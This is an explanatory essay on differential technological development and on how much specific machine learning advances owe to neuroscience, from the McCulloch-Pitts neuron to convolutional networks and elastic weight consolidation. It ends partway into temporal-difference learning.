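# Does Faster Neuroscience Speed Up AI? Brain Research, Brain Emulation and the Order of Technologies

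## What does the question mean, and why does the order of technologies matter?

Neuroscience is the study of brains and nervous systems, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make machines do things that otherwise take intelligence. The two fields have exchanged ideas since the 1940s. This exchange now matters to research funders who hope to use neuroscience to make the arrival of very capable AI safer. A grant for brain mapping might bring a safer technology sooner, a computer model of a human brain with human motives already in it. But the same grant might also produce findings that AI developers can use, and so bring AI sooner.

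Foresight Institute, a non-profit that runs workshops and a grants programme on the subject, hopes that software intelligence based directly on human brains could arrive early enough to reduce the risk from AI that does not share human aims. It also records an older concern, on which no consensus formed, that the neuroscience behind such models might make AI more capable without making it safer. *Differential technological development*, a post by another research funder, lists neuroscience, bioengineering, robotics and AI itself among the fields that could change the long-term future for better or for worse. People who disagree about such grants mostly want the same outcome, but they differ over what effects the money would have and how large those effects would be.

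### Brains, artificial networks and kinds of AI

A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. When it receives enough input from other neurons within a short time, it fires a spike, a pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels down its output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where the spike usually releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with experience, which is a large part of how animals learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 essay, estimates that the human brain has 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses.

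An artificial neural network is far simpler than a brain. Each unit multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function: output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights and b a constant. The weights start out random. In a procedure called backpropagation, a training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works backwards to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The weights correspond only loosely to the strengths of synapses. Developers normally finish training a network before they use it, whereas a brain keeps changing while it works. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, sees very little in common between these networks and brain tissue.

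De novo AI is AI that developers build through engineering and machine learning, without copying any brain. One example is the large language models behind ChatGPT, which learn to predict the next word from huge quantities of text.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would, including learning over long periods. Nobody has made one of any animal, but suppose technicians preserved and scanned a woman's brain, then turned the scan into a model and ran it. The model would remember her childhood and could go on to learn Portuguese. The learning requirement is demanding, and in a 2008 roadmap quoted in Foresight Institute's *Advancing Safe AI*, the researcher Anders Sandberg describes emulation more loosely as "one-to-one modeling of the function of the human brain".

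Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* divides brain emulation into recording brain activity, reconstructing the wiring, and using both to build a digital model of the brain. Reconstructing the wiring is called connectomics, and it produces a connectome, a map of the neurons in all or part of a brain and the connections between them. By Schons's count in October 2025, scientists had completely mapped the brains of nine worms and two fruit flies.

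A partial emulation is a working model of some part or aspect of a brain, or the knowledge needed to build one. Emulation researchers have built only partial emulations so far. One model covers about 52,000 neurons of a mouse's visual cortex, the region that processes sight. Another, BAAIWorm, covers the nervous system of a millimetre-long worm and reproduces the worm's basic movements, but its synapses do not change, so it cannot learn.

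Neuromorphic AI borrows working principles from the brain without reproducing any particular brain. An image recogniser would qualify if its designers copied the visual cortex's arrangement, in which early layers respond to edges and later ones to whole shapes. Neuromorphic AI has no sharp border with either emulation or ordinary machine learning. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, places the simulation of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation, and ordinary machine learning also uses networks whose units began as simplified models of neurons.

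Neuromorphic hardware is different from neuromorphic AI, which can run on ordinary chips. Neuromorphic hardware consists of chips whose circuits imitate features of neurons, such as sparse electrical spikes. Intel's Loihi research chips are an example.

Neurotechnology covers tools that record, map, stimulate or connect to nervous systems. One example is a brain-computer interface, such as implanted electrodes that let a paralysed person move a cursor. Usage of the term varies, and Foresight Institute also counts brain emulation as neurotechnology.

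### Why the order might matter

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the order of technologies matters because bans are unreliable. He reasoned that preventing a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible, and that with something like a self-replicating nanomachine, a single breach of the ban could be fatal. People have more influence over how fast technologies develop, and potentially over their sequence. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of others. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, credits the concept to Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014), but the 2002 paper already has the term and the definition.

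Sandberg illustrates the idea with alternative histories. Vaccines could in principle have come before long sea voyages, and the New World could then have escaped its great epidemics. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, people might have settled in space before they could destroy themselves on Earth. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) gives a real example, low-emission energy, which governments and firms have pushed forward to limit climate change. Sandberg adds the new encryption methods that cryptographers are preparing before quantum computers can break the old ones.

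Encryption is an unusually clear case because better encryption doesn't help anyone build a quantum computer, whereas brain research might help people build AI. By Sandberg's criteria, the approach works best when the protective technology acts directly on the problem, and less well when its effects run through several steps or it has many uses. A brain map has both drawbacks, because it would make AI safer only through a model, then an emulation, then whatever people did with the emulation, and anyone could use the map for something else along the way.

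It is also hard to say which technologies are protective. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, reports hearing well-informed people call brain-computer interfaces "obviously" defensive, since they might help humans keep up with AI, and others call them "obviously" offensive, since a company or government might use them to control people. Superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, is another example. In the 2002 paper that introduced the term "differential technological development", Bostrom put it among the technologies worth having early because it could help with other dangers such as nanotechnology. He allowed one main exception, which concerned whether brain emulation should come before AI. If it mattered that superintelligence should come from "uploading" (emulating human brains) rather than from AI, there would be a reason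 to want nanotechnology first, because it would make uploading much easier.

### When one technology brings another

Technology coupling means that progress towards one technology predictably brings another closer. The idea entered this debate through chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, summarises it as saying that emulation is coupled with neuromorphic AI, so people who try to build the first may get the second. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article from the same year, forecast that emulation projects would probably "spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they delivered even a crude and distorted human-like mind, so on this view the danger comes from unfinished emulation projects.

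Eth expects progress in brain emulation and neuromorphic AI to be linked because both need powerful computers and neuroscience. But neuromorphic AI depends more on conceptual understanding, such as knowing what a circuit is for and why it works, while emulation depends more on detail. The coupling could therefore be tighter for some research projects than for others. Eth favours emulation but accepts that funders should speed it up only in ways that let it gain significantly on neuromorphic AI. Eth explains that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three routes because it would be messier than AI designed from scratch and would still lack the compassion that an emulation inherits from its human original.

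### Measuring the speed-up

The useful measure of neuroscience's effect on AI is the counterfactual speed-up, which is how much earlier an AI capability arrives than it would have without a given piece of work. Knowing only that neuroscience "contributed" to AI tells us very little about the size of that speed-up.

Suppose AI developers take an idea from brain research in year 10, and engineers would otherwise have found it in year 11. The brain research then speeds up AI by at most one year, even if a whole industry grows out of the idea. Without the research, the same industry would start one year later, but with an extra year's progress in computers and data to build on.

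It can also be less than a year behind, because an idea is seldom the only thing missing. *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, an essay on the history of invention, collects cases in which the idea came long before anyone would pay for the device. Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace had the key ideas of the modern computer in the first half of the nineteenth century, and a willing customer appeared with the census of 1890. If a capability needs both an idea and sufficiently cheap computing, it arrives when the later of the two is ready. Some invented dates show the effect, with the idea coming from brain research in year 10 in every case:

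| Engineers alone would find the idea in | Computing is cheap enough from | Capability arrives with the brain research | Capability arrives without it | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 11 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 11 | 1 year |
| Year 11 | Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 12 | None |
| Year 20 | Year 8 | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 years |
| Year 20 | Year 12 | Year 12 | Year 20 | 8 years |

Nobody can observe what would happen without the brain research, so the first column is always a guess, and the answer depends heavily on that guess. Someone who thinks years 11 and 20 are equally likely, with computing already cheap, should expect a speed-up of five and a half years, which is the average of the two cases.

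The effect of a grant depends on what would have happened without it. If other funders would have paid for the same discovery six months later, the grant could have sped up AI by at most six months, even if engineers working without neuroscience would have needed another decade.

### Four routes from brain research to AI

In the most familiar route from neuroscience to AI, a neuroscientist works out how some circuit in the brain learns or filters its input, and a programmer writes software that uses the same principle. This takes the programmer little effort, because they can learn the principle from a published paper and don't need the measurements behind it.

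Brain data can help AI developers even when nobody understands what the data mean. Developers might train a model to predict recordings of brain activity, or use a connectome to constrain which units in a network connect to each other. Such data are currently scarce and expensive. Schons estimates that an hour of recorded neural activity costs thousands to tens of thousands of dollars. The best recordings that can distinguish single cells cover about 80 per cent of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 2 per cent in a mouse and almost none in a human. Language models, by contrast, learn from text that developers collect from the internet.

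Hardware designs are a slower route with wider effects. Surya Ganguli, who researches both brains and AI, contrasts the roughly 20 watts the brain uses with the megawatts AI consumes, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Surya Ganguli*, a summary of one of his talks. A chip that closed part of that gap could make computing cheaper for both de novo and neuromorphic AI. It could also help emulation, so its effect on the order of arrival is hard to predict.

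Neuroscience can also influence AI through people who change fields. Demis Hassabis, for example, earned a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience before co-founding the AI company DeepMind. Researchers who move bring habits of thought and technical skills that leave few traces in the citations historians use to follow ideas. Extra funding for neuroscience could increase this movement by training people whom AI companies later hire, or reduce it by keeping people in neuroscience who would otherwise have left. Few people could move from brain emulation in any case, since the field has only a few hundred researchers worldwide, according to Asimov Press.

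### Three questions

Historians can trace which machine learning methods came from the study of brains, and can sometimes tell whether engineers were close to reaching the same idea on their own.

The past is an imperfect guide to how future neuroscience funding would affect AI, because a grant today adds to a large body of neuroscience that AI developers can already read, and AI research has far more money and people than it did when early AI researchers borrowed ideas from neuroscience.

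Research that speeds up emulation more than AI may not change which arrives first. Suppose that AI would arrive in year 15 and emulation in year 40, and that a research programme brings AI forward by one year and emulation by ten. The gap shrinks by nine years, but AI still comes first, in year 14, and everyone has a year less to prepare for it.

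## Which advances in machine learning came from neuroscience?

According to Huckins, in *The co-evolution of neuroscience and AI*, an account of a 2024 symposium at Stanford University, ChatGPT would not exist without neuroscience. The usual evidence is that ChatGPT runs on an artificial neural network, and such networks began as models of nerve cells. This shows where the idea came from, but not that neuroscience was necessary, because engineers might have reached the same idea without studying the brain.

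A claim that neuroscience influenced an advance in machine learning has to pass four tests. First, the finding about the brain must have come before the invention, which can usually be checked from publication dates. Second, the inventors must have known of the finding and used it. This is harder to establish, because people sometimes add a biological comparison after a method already works. Third, the borrowed feature must matter to how well the finished system works, which an experimenter can test by removing it. Fourth, engineers would have to have taken a long time to find the same thing by another route. That is always a judgement, though it helps to know whether anyone was close to the idea for other reasons.

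The answer also depends on what counts as neuroscience. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran et al., 2017), a review by four DeepMind researchers who think neuroscience has contributed a lot to AI, uses the word in its widest sense, which includes psychology. That is too broad for someone deciding whether to fund brain maps or recordings. An experiment on how rats learn to press levers may have helped AI a great deal, but it didn't require electrodes or a map of the rat's brain.

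### The artificial neuron

By 1943 physiologists knew that a neuron either fires or stays silent, that a signal takes more than half a millisecond to cross a synapse, and that some synapses prevent firing. Abraham, in *(Physio)logical Circuits*, traces the first artificial neuron to a collaboration between a neuropsychiatrist, Warren McCulloch, and a mathematician, Walter Pitts. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, reduced the physiology to five assumptions:

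- A neuron's activity is all or nothing.
- A fixed number of its synapses must be active together to make it fire.
- The only delay that matters is the delay at the synapse.
- A single active inhibitory synapse stops the neuron from firing.
- The wiring never changes.

Under these assumptions, each neuron computes a small piece of logic. A neuron that fires only when both of its inputs are active computes "A and B". If one input is enough, it computes "A or B". If A excites it and B inhibits it, it computes "A and not B". McCulloch and Pitts proved that networks of such units can compute any logical expression of a certain class, and gave a method for designing the network. Their example was an illusion in which a cold object that briefly touches the skin feels hot. In their network, the "hot" neuron fires if the heat receptor has just fired, or if the cold receptor fired and then stopped.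 The "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor stays active for two steps.

McCulloch and Pitts knew that some of their assumptions were false. For instance, they believed that learning permanently alters the nervous system, but they argued that a fixed network on paper could stand in for a changing one. They also proved that, apart from timing, it makes no difference whether an inhibitory synapse blocks a neuron outright or only makes it harder to excite. They took the basic unit from physiology, but showed that much of the other physiological detail did not affect what a network could compute. Their symbolic logic came from philosophers and mathematicians such as Rudolf Carnap and Bertrand Russell.

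These networks could not learn, but *The Perceptron* (Rosenblatt, 1958) described one that could. Its sensory points respond to light and send signals to association units, each connected to a random set of points. An association unit fires if its excitatory inputs exceed its inhibitory inputs by a set threshold. It then signals the response units, which compete until one wins. In the simplest version, an association unit's output becomes stronger every time the unit is active, so the same response is more likely to win when the same pattern appears again.

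Recordings from brains contributed very little to the perceptron. Rosenblatt wrote that neurophysiology had supplied few relevant facts about how brains store memories. He based his theory instead on the ideas of the psychologist Donald Hebb, the cyberneticians Albert Uttley and Ross Ashby, and Friedrich Hayek, an economist who also wrote about the mind. All four supposed that experience changes the connections between cells. Until 1973, neuroscientists had not published work clearly demonstrating that synapses in a mammal's brain can strengthen for long periods, so the perceptron's learning rule drew on a hypothesis that later turned out to be broadly right.

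The artificial neuron passes most of the tests easily. The physiology came first, McCulloch and Pitts used it, and every deep learning system still consists of units descended from theirs. It is much harder to say how long engineers would have taken to invent it without the physiology. Statisticians had fitted weighted sums to data since the early nineteenth century, and in 1936 Ronald Fisher used one to sort irises into species, so engineers could have invented a single trainable unit without neuroscience. Joining thousands of them in layers is a less obvious idea, and it might have taken decades. But large networks became useful only when computers became fast enough to train them, so the technology could have been delayed much less than the idea.

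Neuroscience may also have helped AI by influencing the design of the computer. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that John von Neumann's 1945 report, which set out the design of the modern digital computer, cites only one work, the McCulloch-Pitts paper. But engineers were already building electronic computers by then, and the citation doesn't show that they needed the paper.

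### From the visual cortex to convolutional networks

After the perceptron, researchers most often cite the convolutional network, a design that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The National Academies' *The Bidirectionality of Neuroscience and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records speakers naming both as cases where the brain's architecture inspired machine learning. The convolutional network is the best case for testing this claim, because the original papers show what its inventors took from biology at each step.

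For *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the brains of forty anaesthetised cats while patterns of light appeared on a screen. They mapped each cell's receptive field, the part of the visual field where light affects the cell's firing. They classed 233 of the 303 cells as simple and 70 as complex.

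A simple cell's receptive field consists of parallel strips. Light on an excitatory strip makes the cell fire more, and light on an inhibitory strip beside it makes the cell fire less. A cell with a narrow excitatory strip between two inhibitory ones responds best to a bright slit that exactly covers the middle strip. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually greatly weakened or abolished the response. Light over the whole field had little or no effect, because excitation and inhibition nearly cancelled out.

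A complex cell also needs the right orientation, but it tolerates changes in position. One such cell responded to a horizontal slit almost anywhere in a field three degrees wide. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that a complex cell collects signals from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at slightly different places. An edge at that orientation anywhere in the area then excites at least one simple cell, which excites the complex cell. Hubel and Wiesel called this wiring tentative and warned readers not to take it literally. They also speculated that cells at still higher stages might recognise a whole shape wherever it appeared, so the brain would not need a separate detector for every position.

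In *Neocognitron*, Fukushima (1980), who worked at the research laboratories of the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned the scheme into a computer model. Layers of "S-cells", modelled on simple cells, alternate with layers of "C-cells", modelled on complex cells. Cells in later layers cover more of the image and respond to more complicated features. Fukushima knew that the hierarchy was a simplification, because physiologists had found complex cells that take input directly from the relay station between the eye and the cortex, rather than through simple cells. He kept the hierarchy as a description of the main flow of information.

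To turn a simple cell into a piece of software, a programmer writes its receptive field as a small grid of weights, called a filter, with positive numbers for excitatory regions and negative numbers for inhibitory ones. The program lays the filter over one part of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the results. It then moves the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation:

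y(i, j) = Σₐ Σ_b w(a, b) · x(i + a, j + b)

Here x is the brightness of a pixel, w is a weight and y is the output at position (i, j). Machine learning researchers call this operation convolution, although mathematicians would first flip the filter.

A filter with three rows, each with the weights −1, 2, −1, works like a simple cell that responds most strongly to a bright vertical line. Suppose the image is three pixels high and six wide, and is black (0) except for a white (1) line filling one column. The filter fits at four positions. Where its middle column covers the line, the output is 3 × 2 = 6. Where a side column covers the line, the output is 3 × (−1) = −3. The program changes negative outputs to zero, since a cell can't fire fewer than zero spikes. The software version of a complex cell then keeps the larger of two neighbouring outputs, a step called pooling.

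| Column with the line | Filter output at the four positions | With negatives set to zero | After pooling in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6, −3, 0, 0 | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| 3 | −3, 6, −3, 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6, 0 |
| 4 | 0, −3, 6, −3 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 6 |

The line can move from column 2 to column 3 without changing the pooled result, just as a slit can move a little within a complex cell's field. Moving it to column 4 changes the result, so a practical network repeats filtering and pooling several times to tolerate larger shifts. A completely white image gives zero everywhere, because −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and so does a horizontal line across the whole image.

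*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network that used this design to read postcodes on American mail. The first layer had four filters, each covering five by five pixels, and the next layer averaged their outputs in blocks of two by two, another form of pooling. A second round of filtering and averaging led to ten output units, one for each digit. Fukushima's network had sorted patterns without being told what they were, but Le Cun and colleagues gave theirs the right answers and used backpropagation to adjust all the filters. After three days of training on a workstation, it misread 3.4 per cent of the test digits. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, 1998) describes a bank system containing such a network that was reading several million cheques a day.

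### Shared weights

In the formula above, the weights w do not depend on the position (i, j), so every position in the image uses the same filter. In the 1989 network, each filter in the first layer served 576 units with 26 numbers, 25 weights and a constant. If every unit had learned its own weights and constant, each filter would have needed 14,976 numbers. The whole network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers, which allowed it to learn from fewer than ten thousand examples.

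Sharing weights has no known counterpart in the brain. Cells in different parts of the visual cortex each have their own synapses, and no known mechanism copies a change in one cell's synapses to all the others. Fukushima's program strengthened the connections of the S-cell that responded most strongly and made the same change to every other cell of its type. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses behave this way. The nearest evidence he could offer was that nerve fibres from the eye reconnect in an orderly pattern when they regrow in fish and amphibians.

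*What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (Gershman, 2024) argues that the recordings were evidence against using identical filters across the whole image. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel found simple cells whose receptive fields were between 4 and 10 degrees across and differed in layout and eye preference. In 1974 they showed that receptive fields grow larger away from the centre of gaze. A network that uses identical filters everywhere ignores this variation and works better as a result.

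Le Cun and colleagues justified shared weights by geometry, reasoning that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in other parts. They credited the technique to a 1986 book chapter by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. Cybertronai's *T-C discrimination* describes the chapter's experiment, in which a network learned to tell the letter T from the letter C by sliding one three-by-three detector across a small grid.

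### Did convolutional networks need the cat's brain?

Fukushima built on Hubel and Wiesel's work, and Le Cun and colleagues later compared their own filtering and averaging layers to his neocognitron. *Convolutional Networks and Applications in Vision* (LeCun, Kavukcuoglu and Farabet, 2010) described the whole approach as rooted in Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper.

The same article describes an experiment that helps to show how much one borrowed part contributes. The network had to sort photographs of objects into about a hundred categories. LeCun and colleagues tested it with and without contrast normalisation, a step which they took from models of biological vision and which adjusts each unit's output according to the activity around it. When they trained the whole network, adding this step raised the recognition rate from 59.5 to 64.7 per cent. When they left the filters at random values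 and trained only the final classifier, it raised the rate from 33.7 to 62.9 per cent. The step therefore helped far more when the network could not learn its own filters, and training the filters made up for most of its absence. If this holds more widely, knowledge of the brain matters less as developers get better at training.

Engineers were probably close to convolutional networks in the 1980s. Fukushima mentions that makers of optical character readers had long wanted a method that could cope with shifted letters. Le Cun and colleagues treated the advantages of combining local features as well known, and the 1986 chapter already had the shared weights. But all of these people knew some biology, so their closeness to the idea is weak evidence that engineers would have reached it just as fast without Hubel and Wiesel. A delay of a few years seems more likely than one of decades. That could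 have held back the cheque readers of the 1990s, but it would hardly have affected the breakthroughs in image recognition after 2012, which depended on faster computers and much larger collections of images.

### Backpropagation and the transformer

Modern language models depend on two further inventions that owe little to brain data. One is backpropagation, the procedure for training them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) applied it to "neurone-like units", but the procedure is an application of the chain rule from calculus and did not come from brain recordings or anatomical studies. Neuroscientists still argue about whether the brain does anything similar.

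Hassabis and colleagues say that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first saw what backpropagation meant for the study of intelligence, but not that it came from brain data. If so, brain research helped AI by bringing the right people together. That may have been a real help, but it is a much weaker reason to expect new discoveries about the brain to improve AI.

The other invention is the transformer, the network design that large language models use. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and it advanced AI by moving away from a design that looked more like the brain. That earlier design, the recurrent network, reads a sentence one word at a time and carries a memory forward, somewhat as a brain does. A transformer takes in all the words together and labels each with its place in the sentence. The Transmitter calls transformers strikingly unlike brains, because they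 have no internal activity that carries on from one step to the next and no sense of time.

### Attention

The transformer's central operation has a name from psychology, "attention". Each word gets a list of numbers called a query, and every word it might relate to gets another list called a key. The program multiplies the query by each key to get a score s, and turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

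share of word j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give shares of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent, and the network mixes information from the three words in those proportions. The Transmitter objects that this measures how strongly words relate to each other, whereas human attention depends on expectations and deliberate control. The operation also multiplies one set of activities by another, which would be awkward to build out of neurons.

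Hassabis and colleagues have better evidence for a different kind of attention. When a person looks at a crowded scene, their eyes and attention jump from one place to another. In the early 2010s, the designers of some image recognition networks copied this. Their networks processed one small patch of an image in detail, then selected the next one. This helped the networks ignore irrelevant objects and reduced the computation needed for large images. The designers used earlier studies of vision, but their networks did not become the standard way to recognise images.

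The transformer descends from a 2014 translation system that learned to give more weight to some words of the original sentence than to others as it produced each word of the translation. Hassabis and colleagues connect that system with research on how people direct attention to the contents of memory. Its designers also had an engineering reason, since earlier systems had to compress a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and did badly on long sentences. Letting the network look back at the original words is an obvious remedy. Huckins traces the transformer's ancestry to attention research in psychology. That may be right about the general idea and the name, but nobody has pointed to a finding about the brain that the calculation came from.

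### Rectified units and dropout

A rectified linear unit outputs max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, as in the example of the vertical line. Older networks usually put x through an S-shaped curve, which is almost flat at both ends. Where the curve is flat, changing the weights hardly alters the output, so backpropagation makes only very small adjustments to them. A rectified linear unit doesn't have this problem when its input is positive.

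Neuroscience has a stronger claim to the function max(0, x) than one might expect, because Fukushima used it in 1980 and explained that a cell's output stands for its firing rate, which is never negative. But this resemblance may not be why the function works. In their experiment on photographs, LeCun and colleagues used a different kind of rectification, which turns negative outputs into positive ones of the same size. Firing rates don't behave this way, yet the 
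change raised a trained network's recognition rate from 29.7 to 59.5 per cent, probably in part because positive and negative outputs no longer cancelled when the network averaged them. Since max(0, x) is also one of the simplest functions to try, engineers would very likely have found it by trial and error.

Dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012, switches off a random selection of units for each training example. This prevents units from relying on particular partners, and the network performs better on new examples. Hassabis and colleagues say that the random firing of real neurons motivated it. The Transmitter lists it under synaptic failure, a different biological fact. In a fuller paper in 2014, the inventors said they were motivated by a theory that sexual reproduction evolved because it keeps changing which genes work together, so each gene has to be useful on its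 own. Since these accounts give three different sources for the idea, it is hard to credit neuroscience with much. Statisticians already knew that averaging many models reduces errors, and dropout achieves a similar effect with less computation.

### Experience replay and elastic weight consolidation

In 2015 DeepMind published a system that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. It stored its past moves and their results, and trained on random selections from this store. This method, called "experience replay", kept the system from learning from long runs of nearly identical moments, which would have made training unstable. Hassabis and colleagues write that theories of memory directly inspired the method. According to those theories, the hippocampus, deep in the brain, records new events quickly and replays them during sleep and rest so the cortex can absorb them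 gradually.

The dates do not support the claim that experience replay came from neuroscience. Long-Ji Lin published the method, under that name, in 1992, as a way for robots to get more use out of experiences that were hard to collect. An experiment from 1989 had shown that hippocampal cells that were active while a rat was awake fired more during its next sleep. But the well-known recordings of groups of cells becoming active together again appeared in 1994, and the studies that Hassabis and colleagues cite date from 1995 and later. The two kinds of replay also differ, because the hippocampus tends to replay events in sequence, while the Atari system drew moments at random to break up sequences.

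Hassabis and other members of the DeepMind team knew the neuroscience well, and it may have given them the confidence to revive an old method. If so, neuroscience perhaps sped up their work by a few months or years, but they could have taken the method from Lin. The theory they admired also came partly from AI. Hassabis and colleagues note that it was proposed to solve a problem in artificial networks, which tend to forget an old task when they learn a new one.

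Elastic weight consolidation deals with the same problem, and it has a better claim to come from the brain. Microscope studies of living animals had shown that learning enlarges some synapses, that these changes can last for months while the animal learns other things, and that erasing them makes it forget. In 2017 DeepMind researchers gave artificial networks a similar kind of protection. After the network learns task A, the program estimates how important each weight is to that task. While the network learns task B, the program adds a penalty for changing those weights:

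penalty = (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of a weight after task A, Fᵢ is its importance, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight of importance 1 by 1. Hassabis and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that holds each weight near its old value.

The neuroscience findings came before the method, its designers cite them, and the method consists entirely of protecting important weights. But the same formula follows from a standard approximation in Bayesian statistics, in which what the network learned from task A becomes the starting assumption for task B, so a statistician could have derived it without knowing about synapses. The method has also had far less effect on AI than convolutional networks or the transformer.

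### How large is the debt?

Hassabis and colleagues argue that only a few of the countless possible designs for an intelligent machine would work, and that the brain is the only known working example. They say studying it can suggest new methods and show that an existing one is worth pursuing. If an algorithm performs poorly but the brain turns out to use it too, engineers have a reason to keep working on it.

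Gershman doubts that people can discover principles just by looking at brain data. Researchers have to know what kind of pattern to look for, and that knowledge usually comes from outside biology. The efficient coding theory of the senses, for example, came from Claude Shannon's work on communication. Gershman concludes that the brain inspired AI researchers only loosely and that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience. On this view, brain research can help check engineers' ideas. If engineers propose an algorithm and neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain, that suggests the engineers are on the right track. Both sides therefore accept that brain research can help engineers choose between methods, but they disagree about whether it supplies the methods.

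Hassabis and colleagues sometimes interpret the same case differently from Gershman. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network that can recover a complete memory from a fragment. Hassabis and colleagues say this is how AI acquired a concept of memory from neuroscience. Gershman treats networks of this kind as an example of neuroscience borrowing from statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. Both descriptions are accurate, since Hopfield used the mathematics of physics to answer a question about memory.

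Much of the disagreement disappears once psychology is counted separately. Many of the examples in the review by Hassabis and colleagues come from experiments on behaviour or from theories of the mind. The idea behind networks that "learn to learn" goes back to Harry Harlow's work with animals in 1949. Networks with a separate memory store resemble a psychological model of working memory. Temporal-difference learning, a method for learning from rewards, came out of studies of animal conditioning. The review also sometimes cites a resemblance without showing that there was any influence, as when it notes "close parallels" between an important type of recurrent network and earlier models based on the brain.

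Gershman's argument also has a gap. He names four standard examples of biological influence but closely examines only two, convolutional networks and learning from rewards. He only mentions the artificial neuron, which is the strongest of the four. An idea can come from neuroscience even if the person who borrowed it left out or contradicted some biological details. Fukushima knew that the model of the visual cortex was simplified, but he still took the layers of local filters and pooling from it.

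Judging from these cases, neuroscience gave AI its basic unit and an early design for machine vision, but its contributions since the 1980s have been smaller and easier to replace. The early contributions were principles simple enough to state in a few sentences, and none required a detailed map of a brain.

| Advance | Did the brain finding come first? | Did the inventors use it? | Does the borrowed part do real work? | Would engineers soon have found it anyway? | Verdict |
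|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron (1943) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Large debt, speed-up unknown |
| Perceptron's learning rule (1958) | No, only a hypothesis | Yes, the hypothesis | Yes, as a general principle | Probably | Debt mainly to psychology |
| Layers of filters and pooling (1980) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably within some years | Real debt, modest speed-up |
| Shared weights (1980, 1986) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Engineering |
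| Backpropagation (1986) | No | No | Nothing borrowed | Yes | Mathematics |
| Rectified linear units (1980) | Yes | Yes, by Fukushima | Yes, though perhaps not for biological reasons | Yes | Small debt |
| Dropout (2012) | Yes | Loosely, if at all | The randomness does | Probably | Weak analogy |
| Networks that look in glimpses (2010–2014) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Real debt, little lasting effect |
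| Attention in transformers (2014–2017) | No specific finding | The name and a general idea | Not the biological part | Probably | Slight debt, to psychology |
| Experience replay (1992) | No | Not by Lin, later by DeepMind | Yes | Yes, Lin did | Engineering first, encouragement from neuroscience later |
| Elastic weight consolidation (2017) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Real debt, limited effect |

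## What has AI given to neuroscience?

AI researchers have given neuroscientists theories about what brains compute, and software for collecting and analysing brain data. Gershman thinks that ideas mostly went from AI to neuroscience, and the best evidence for this is a learning rule for machines that turned out to describe cells in the midbrain. The software matters more directly to the order in which technologies are developed, because brain emulation needs huge amounts of detailed data, and AI now does much of the work of turning raw images of brain tissue into maps.

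### Temporal-difference learning

The learning rule began with experiments on animals. If food always follows a light, a rat comes to expect food when the light appears. If an experimenter then adds a sound to the light and food still follows, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this effect, known as blocking, by supposing that animals learn only when a reward differs from what they expected. The rat already expects food because of the light, so it has almost nothing to learn when the sound is added. But their rule treated each trial as a single event, so it could not represent when the food would come.

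Engineers dealt with time through dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. It defines the value of a situation as the immediate reward plus the value of whatever situation comes next. A planner who knows how situations follow one another can calculate these values, but an animal or a robot usually doesn't know this. In the early 1980s Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference (TD) learning, a way to learn the values from experience. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) write in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that behavioural data on animals originally inspired the method.

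The value V(t) is the total reward that the learner can expect from time t until the end of the trial, with later rewards counting for less:

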